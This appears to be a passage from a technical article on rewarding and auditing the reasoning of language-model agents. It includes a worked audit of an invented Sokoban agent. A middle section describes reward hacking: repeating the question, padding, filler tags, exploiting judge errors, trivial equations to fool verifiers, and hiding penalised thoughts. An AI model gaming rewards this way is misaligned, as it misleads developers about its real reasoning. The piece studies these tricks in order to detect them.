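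Both weights were 1 in the best setting. Causal importance was calculated from cuts at every tenth of the text, instead of after every token, to save computation. Measuring sufficiency required a second model, GPT-4o mini, as the verifier.

Each bonus raised both measures, and accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training. The reasoning also contained more intermediate steps specific to the task. However, the bonuses did not reliably improve accuracy where the original model solved almost nothing, because when every attempt fails, $r_{\mathrm{out}}$ is the same for all of them and only the bonus differs. Training then favours clearer or more influential reasoning, but nothing in the reward identifies the right answer.

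The equal weights affect the two bonuses differently. Sufficiency is 0 or 1, so a wrong answer with sufficient reasoning gets the same reward as a correct answer with vague reasoning. Causal importance can't exceed 0.69, so with that bonus a fully correct answer always gets a higher reward than a completely wrong one. A developer could give the sufficiency bonus only to correct answers, but this would also remove the incentive to write failed attempts clearly, and clear writing makes mistakes easier to find.

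### A few expert traces first

If the model rarely writes useful reasoning, it can imitate some before reinforcement learning starts. Yu and colleagues selected eight kinds of puzzle on which both measures had ended near zero, including matrix rotation and small sudokus. They had a stronger model, o3-mini, explain solutions as if to a student. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B to reproduce the explanations, without training it on the separate final answers, and continued with ordinary outcome rewards. These are the approximate values at the end:

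| Expert traces | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Most of the improvement came from the first 64 traces. Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without traces and reached roughly 50% to 63% in runs with more traces.

Training on traces can help where the bonuses can't because the traces show the model how to solve the puzzle. A full trace usually contains the result, even if training leaves out the separate answer. According to Hanna and Corrado's theory, an outcome reward may be enough to keep helpful thoughts once the model can write them.

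The evidence for both the bonuses and the traces comes from single-turn puzzles. In a long agent task, a few traces may not cover the situations the agent gets into after its own mistakes. GTR addresses this by correcting the agent's thoughts throughout training, which takes much more compute.

### How agents can game these rewards

A model can easily game sufficiency by repeating the question. In the earlier problem, 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four. A thought that only restates these figures shows no working, but it counts as sufficient because a strong verifier can calculate 7.2% from it.

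Yu and colleagues therefore created a stricter score, for which they also delete paraphrases of the question from the reasoning. This score rose during training too, so the improvement did not come only from copying. But it may underrate some good explanations, because an explanation often has to repeat the facts it uses.

Padding can raise causal importance. In the earlier example, causal importance was about 0.03 when the decisive step came after the first tenth of the text. If the same step comes after nine tenths, it is about 0.25. An agent could therefore earn nine times the bonus by putting a long, useless introduction before that step. Comparing the position of the decisive step before and after training would reveal this padding.

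Rewarding tags encourages filler. Under the simple average in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a failed attempt with perfect tag scores receives 0.75, while a successful one with no matching tags receives 0.25. Their mathematics experiments rewarded even simpler filler. The reward counted a correct answer, a box around the answer, a marker such as "Step 1", and the presence of the right answer anywhere in the text, so a wrong answer in a box with "Step 1" above it would receive half the maximum reward.

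On the MATH competition problems, accuracy fell from 59.1% with the outcome reward to 54.9% with this average. On easier word problems, it rose slightly, from 82.9% to 83.6%. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the model traded reasoning for formatting. But as with RAGEN's tag penalty, the pressure to follow the format ends once every attempt does so, and habits from early in training may therefore have caused much of the harm.

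A model judge is harder to satisfy with a single phrase, but it makes mistakes that an agent can learn to exploit. VAGEN's agents, for example, learned a sentence about reaching the gift, and their judge accepted it in many positions. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) calls reward hacking and bias inevitable with model-based rewards. That seems too strong, since the judge in Xu and colleagues' experiments improved average accuracy.

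Judges are particularly unreliable on long tasks. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked six frontier models to find the first mistake in agents' attempts at software engineering and computer-use tasks. The best scores were 26.8% and 32.3% respectively. A 4B model trained on human labels did better than all six, so a small specialised judge may be a better choice than a large general one. An agent trained against it could still learn its weaknesses.

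*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that fixed rules are usually easier to compute, easier to interpret and harder to game than learned rewards. But rules can still be gamed, as the title of Helff, Delfosse and colleagues' *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) suggests. For example, if a mathematics checker scores an answer by the share of its equations that are true, an agent with one true and one false equation could raise its score from 50% to 90% by adding eight trivial ones like "2 + 2 = 4".

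Penalties have a related problem: penalising unwanted thoughts can teach a model to stop writing them while the behaviour continues.

### Why the audit needs a separate measure

All these tricks exploit the difference between a measure and the quality it is supposed to represent. Let $Q$ be the quality we want, such as how much useful working the reasoning contains. The measure $M$ also includes an error $E$, which covers anything else that raises the score:

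$$M = Q + E, \qquad \text{so after training} \qquad \Delta M = \Delta Q + \Delta E$$

When $M$ is the reward, training reinforces a higher $E$ as readily as a higher $Q$. Suppose one attempt gains 0.4 by showing its working and another, otherwise equal, gains 0.4 by copying the question. Both get the same advantage. If the model copies more often than it explains, copying also has more chances to be reinforced. A rise in $M$ after training could therefore come from either $E$ or $Q$, even if $M$ was accurate before training.

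A second measure, $N = Q + F$, can help separate the two if training hasn't also increased its error, $F$. Developers therefore can't use the same measure as both reward and audit, and need to hold at least one measure out of training. For example, if sufficiency rises from 0.2 to 0.7 while causal importance stays at 0.05, the agent has probably learned to write explanations for the verifier without using them.

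The held-out measure must also have different weaknesses from the rewarded one. The stricter sufficiency score blocks one trick but is otherwise the same test, so an agent that exploits the verifier in another way could raise both scores. Causal importance is a better check on a sufficiency bonus because it depends on the model's own answer. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, each bonus also raised the other measure, which is more convincing than the rise in the rewarded measure. But longer reasoning tended to go with higher scores on both, so an auditor should also compare texts of similar length.

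A measure can lose its independence even if it is never part of the reward formula. Yu and colleagues chose their weights of 1 by comparing the two measures and accuracy across several settings. If a developer trains 20 agents and keeps the one with the best audit score, that score will probably be too optimistic. Cheng and colleagues avoid this problem for task success by training agents on 80% of the training tasks, choosing the reward formula using the other 20%, and reporting results only on a test set they did not use in the search.

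### Choosing a reward

Readers can't use the published success rates to rank these methods. Wang, who ran the dark-room experiments, lists ALFWorld results for ordinary GRPO that range from 53.5% to about 83%, depending on the model and the set of tasks. Gains over a baseline in the same paper are more informative, but they still depend on how good the baseline was. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026), for example, reports that its step rewards beat GRPO by 23.7 points in familiar rooms and 29.2 points in new ones, but these gains don't show whether its agents' thoughts improved.

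The information a developer already has is a better basis for the choice:

| Method | Information needed | Extra cost | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver's step reward | A solver that works from any position | Four responses per position and a solver run | Sudoku success rose from 29.0% with GRPO to 80.6% | Ignores false thoughts before good moves |
| Fixed checks | Logged evidence, calculations or test results | Writing and running the rules | HotpotQA accuracy rose from 57.7% to 60.2% | Trivial true statements may pass |
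| Tagged reasoning | Rules that match tags with actions | Very low, unless a search chooses the formula (40 to 128 short training runs in one version) | RLVMR reached 56.3% on new types of task, against 29.7% for an outcome reward | The agent may tag filler |
| Sufficiency bonus | A strong verifier model | Two verifier answers per attempt | Both measures rose at similar accuracy | Repeating the question can earn the bonus |
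| Causal-importance bonus | The model's answer probabilities | About ten extra calculations per attempt | Both measures rose at similar accuracy | Padding can earn the bonus |
| Expert traces | Correct worked solutions | One-off; 64 traces gave most of the benefit | Causal importance ended near 0.4 instead of 0.05 | The model may copy the expert's errors |

For a small game with a solver, the step reward is the natural first choice, and the developer can reserve the comparison between thoughts and the true state for the audit. If the agent almost never succeeds, the developer should use expert traces before adding any bonus for reasoning. If the agent already performs well but its thoughts are vague, a sufficiency bonus may be worth trying, with causal importance held out for evaluation.

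## A worked audit of one agent

The agent in this audit and all its numbers are invented. Its developer trained a small language model on Sokoban puzzles with a six-by-six grid and one box, using RAGEN's rewards. The agent makes one move per turn and has ten turns. It solved 108 of 512 new puzzles, or 21%, with a 95% interval from 18% to 25%. A typical thought reads, "The box is above me and the target is above the box, so I push up." The developer wants to know whether such thoughts explain the agent's moves.

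The auditor runs the easiest checks first and the one that needs new training runs last. Before looking at any results, the auditor also decides to call two agents "equally good" only if the whole interval for the difference between them lies within 5 points of zero. Without such a margin, a test too small to find any difference would make every pair of agents look equal. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) takes the same precaution, and also compares two samples from one model to check that the method finds no difference where none exists.

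### Training logs

The auditor first checks whether training broke down or the thoughts became generic. The spread of rewards and the gradient norm stayed steady, but responses shrank from about 300 tokens to 90. To test whether the thoughts depend on the input, the auditor takes one thought from each of 256 fixed starting positions, divides them into batches of 64, and computes each thought's probability given every position in its batch. The thought is most probable given its own position in 210 cases (82%, interval 77% to 86%), compared with 1.6% expected by chance.

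This rules out template collapse but not false or idle thoughts, and the shorter responses could be a good or a bad sign. The auditor needs to know what the agent can do before examining its thoughts.

### Changed puzzles

The auditor redraws the 512 puzzles with new symbols and explains the symbols in the prompt. The agent solves 101 puzzles, compared with 108 with the old symbols. It solves 40 only with the old symbols and 33 only with the new ones. The change in success rate is −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −4.6 to +1.9, so there is no good evidence that the agent depends on the old symbols.

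Next, the auditor rotates each puzzle by a quarter turn, which leaves the difficulty unchanged but stops a memorised sequence of moves from working. The average over all 512 puzzles could fail to reveal memorisation, because a sequence that fails on one turned puzzle may happen to solve another. The auditor therefore looks only at the 108 puzzles the agent had solved. Some of those successes were lucky, so the agent also retries the unturned versions. It solves 74 of the unturned puzzles and 70 of the turned ones, a difference of −4 percentage points (−13 to +5). An agent relying on memorised sequences would have failed nearly all the turned ones.

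The third check sorts the original puzzles by their solution:

| Pushes needed | Puzzles | Solved | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one direction | 170 | 96 (56%) | 49% to 64% |
| In two directions | 342 | 12 (3.5%) | 2% to 6% |

The agent can walk to a box and push it straight, but it rarely walks around the box to push it in another direction. This could be a shortcut or a missing skill, since the puzzles that need pushes in two directions are also longer. In either case, the agent's thoughts may have no effect on its actions simply because a straight push needs no reasoning, so the auditor will have to examine the harder puzzles separately.

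### Claims and decision tags

To check the thoughts against the grid, the auditor samples one turn from each of 400 attempts at different puzzles, using only turns at which the puzzle was still solvable. Turns from the same attempt would resemble each other, so sampling several would make the result look more precise than it is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the standard error on one set of reading questions tripled after allowing for questions that shared a passage.

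In 352 of the 400 thoughts, the agent states where the box is, and 320 of those claims are true (91%, interval 87% to 93%). The other 48 thoughts are too vague to check. When the auditor checks the same claims against randomly chosen grids, only 31% are true, so the agent must be reading the grid.

The auditor then reruns the 400 turns with a prompt that asks for the decision in a tag before the command. The decision and the command match in 396 turns (99%, interval 97% to nearly 100%), but this is weak evidence because the agent only has to copy one word. The 32 false claims are more informative, because in 25 of those turns the move suited the real grid and not the false description. Something other than the description seems to determine the moves, so the auditor's next step is to remove the thoughts.

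### Removing the thought

At the same 400 positions, the auditor makes the agent choose a move without first writing a thought. Its most probable move changes in 24 cases (6%, interval 4% to 9%). As a control, the auditor has the agent write a new thought at each position, which changes the move in 20 cases (5%, interval 3% to 8%). Removing the thought therefore changes the move only slightly more often than replacing it.

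To test whether the agent is following a plan from an earlier turn, the auditor also deletes the earlier thoughts. The move changes in only 26 cases.

Of the 400 positions, 268 come from two-direction puzzles, where thinking ought to help most. The agent's most probable move is one of the best moves listed by a solver in 118 of these positions with the thought and 119 without it. The gain from thinking, meaning the difference between these two rates, is −0.4 percentage points (−3.2 to +2.5). Thinking therefore shows no clear benefit on these harder puzzles either.

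### A twin trained without thoughts

An agent may need thoughts to learn a task even if it no longer needs them afterwards. To test this, the developer trains a second agent with the same settings but no thoughts. It solves 104 of the 512 puzzles, four fewer than the original agent.

Both agents must take the test under the same conditions, because a change in settings can reverse a comparison. *What Broke & Why* describes a trained 14B model that was 16.7 points ahead when it always chose the most probable token, but 23.6 points behind with its thinking mode on. In this audit, the only intended difference between the agents is whether they write thoughts.

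The agent leads its twin by 0.8 points. They attempted the same puzzles, of which both solved 70, the agent alone solved 38, and the twin alone solved 34. Comparing them puzzle by puzzle gives an interval for the lead of −2.5 to +4.0 points, which is within the 5-point margin. If they had attempted different puzzles, the interval would run from −4.2 to +5.7, which is too wide for that margin.

### How many attempts?

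Miller's formula gives the number of puzzles needed to detect a real difference. In the simplest case, with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ on separate sets of puzzles, each agent needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For 20% against 25%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,091. If both agents attempt the same puzzles, the number depends on how often only one of them succeeds, which was 14% of the time for the agent and its twin:

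| Success rates | Separate puzzles | Same puzzles, 14% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 25% | 1,091 | 434 |
| 20% and 30% | 291 | 103 |

The 103 is optimistic, since two agents that differ by ten points would probably disagree more often. These numbers are also counts of distinct puzzles. Ten attempts at each of 109 puzzles are less informative than one attempt at each of 1,090, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, warns against treating repeated attempts as independent.

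### Why one training run is not enough

Testing these two trained models on more puzzles would measure them better, but it would not show how they would have turned out with different random choices during training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), researchers trained a simulated robot ten times, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The two groups' results differed significantly (p = 0.0016).

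Language agents' scores also vary between runs, but not always by much. *RLiD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a standard deviation between runs of 2.7 points for a Sokoban agent and 5.2 points for an agent on a number game. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), three nearly identical runs of an 8B agent differed by about 1.6 to 2.0 points on average, and much of the variation on individual tests came from the limited number of test tasks.

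If $s$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ the difference to detect, each kind of agent needs about $2(1.96+0.84)^2 s^2/\delta^2$ runs:

| Standard deviation between runs | To detect 5 points | To detect 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 points | 5 runs | 2 runs |
| 5 points | 16 runs | 4 runs |

These are minimums, because the formula treats the standard deviation as known. An estimate from only a few runs is rough, and *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, warns that it can be too low. On most of the benchmark's tasks, though, runs beyond the fifth added little precision.

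The developer trains five more agents and five more twins, making six of each. The agents average 20.5% (standard deviation 2.2 points), and the twins average 20.7% (standard deviation 2.0 points). The difference is −0.2 points, and its interval, from −2.9 to +2.5, is within the margin. This interval treats each training run as one observation. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) uses a related method that repeatedly resamples the runs, then the test items within them. Resampling only the items would ignore the variation between training runs.

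### Which explanations are left?

The results seem to conflict. The thoughts are specific to their puzzles, mostly true, and consistent with the moves. Yet the agent chooses the same moves without them, and the twins do just as well.

The logs rule out template collapse, and the repeated runs make a lucky twin an unlikely explanation. The remaining explanations are that the agent cannot act on its thoughts at all, or that it can but does not need to while it can see the grid.

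To separate these, the auditor selects 120 positions where the best move is left or right and replaces each thought with one written for the mirror image:

| Grid | Moves that follow the swapped thought | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 9 of 120 (7.5%) | 4% to 14% |
| Hidden | 101 of 120 (84%) | 77% to 90% |

The second explanation is right. The agent can act on its thoughts, but when it can see the grid, as it can in normal use, it relies on the grid instead. It may have correctly rejected the swapped thoughts as false, but removing its own thoughts, which were mostly true, also made almost no difference.

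Other agents would produce other combinations of results:

| Likely reading | Claims about the grid | Changed puzzles | Thought removed | Twin without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest but idle thoughts | Mostly true | Success holds | Same moves | As good |
| False thoughts, sound policy | Often false | Success holds | Same moves | As good |
| Shallow strategy, faithfully described | True, and the agent states its habit | Success drops | Moves may change | Often as good |
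| Weak agent that reasons sincerely and badly | Often false, or the conclusion doesn't follow | Success is low throughout | Moves change | As good or better |
| Ambiguous | Mostly true | Success holds | Moves change | As good |

The ambiguous case has two possible explanations. The agent may really work out its moves in writing, while its twin has learned to do the same work without text. Or the agent may depend on having some thought in its input, whatever it says, so that any gap disrupts its moves. Replacing the missing thoughts with neutral text of the same length would help to tell these apart. If the original moves return, the content of the thoughts didn't matter. Otherwise, the question could stay open, because the neutral text may itself be disrupting the agent.

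Real agents won't always fit one row. The imaginary agent belongs mainly in the first, but also partly in the third, because it has a habit of pushing straight and describes that habit openly.

### Choosing a remedy

If the developer only wanted the agent to solve more puzzles, removing the thoughts would be a reasonable start. Chen and colleagues compared ways of training a half-billion-parameter model on Sokoban. It solved 5.9% of puzzles when it wrote up to 30 words of reasoning before answering, 16.3% when it wrote only an answer, and 44.5% when it chose from a menu of moves without writing anything. The last result also depended on a training correction that discouraged the agent from always favouring the same label. Without that correction, the menu agent solved only 5.9%.

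But this developer wants thoughts that explain the moves. A reward for true descriptions would mostly reinforce something the agent already does. A bonus for causal importance might make its thoughts affect its moves more without teaching it how to get around a box. A solver's step reward would probably improve its moves, but the agent could earn that reward by using the grid alone and ignoring its thoughts.

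The auditor therefore recommends expert traces. The developer prepares 64 worked solutions to two-direction puzzles, each explaining where the player must stand before the second push and how to get there. A program checks every statement against the grid. The agent learns to imitate the explanations and then trains with the same rewards as before. The number 64 comes from Yu and colleagues' work on single-turn puzzles, so it is only a starting point here.

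The held-out measure is the gain from thinking on new two-direction puzzles, which was −0.4 points before the remedy. It isn't part of any reward, and the developer must not use it to choose between versions of the agent.

A higher success rate would not show that the explanations helped, because the traces also teach the agent which moves to make. In RAGEN, the agent that Wang and colleagues trained on solved examples did well without any reasoning. The developer therefore trains new twins on the same 64 solutions with the explanations deleted.

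The auditor decides in advance that the remedy passes only if thinking adds at least 10 points on average over six training runs and the agents solve more puzzles than the new twins. If both groups solve more puzzles but the gain from thinking stays near zero, the agents have learned better moves from the traces, but their thoughts still don't help. If the gain rises but the twins do just as well, the result is the ambiguous one in the table, and the developer should try the neutral text before calling the remedy a success.
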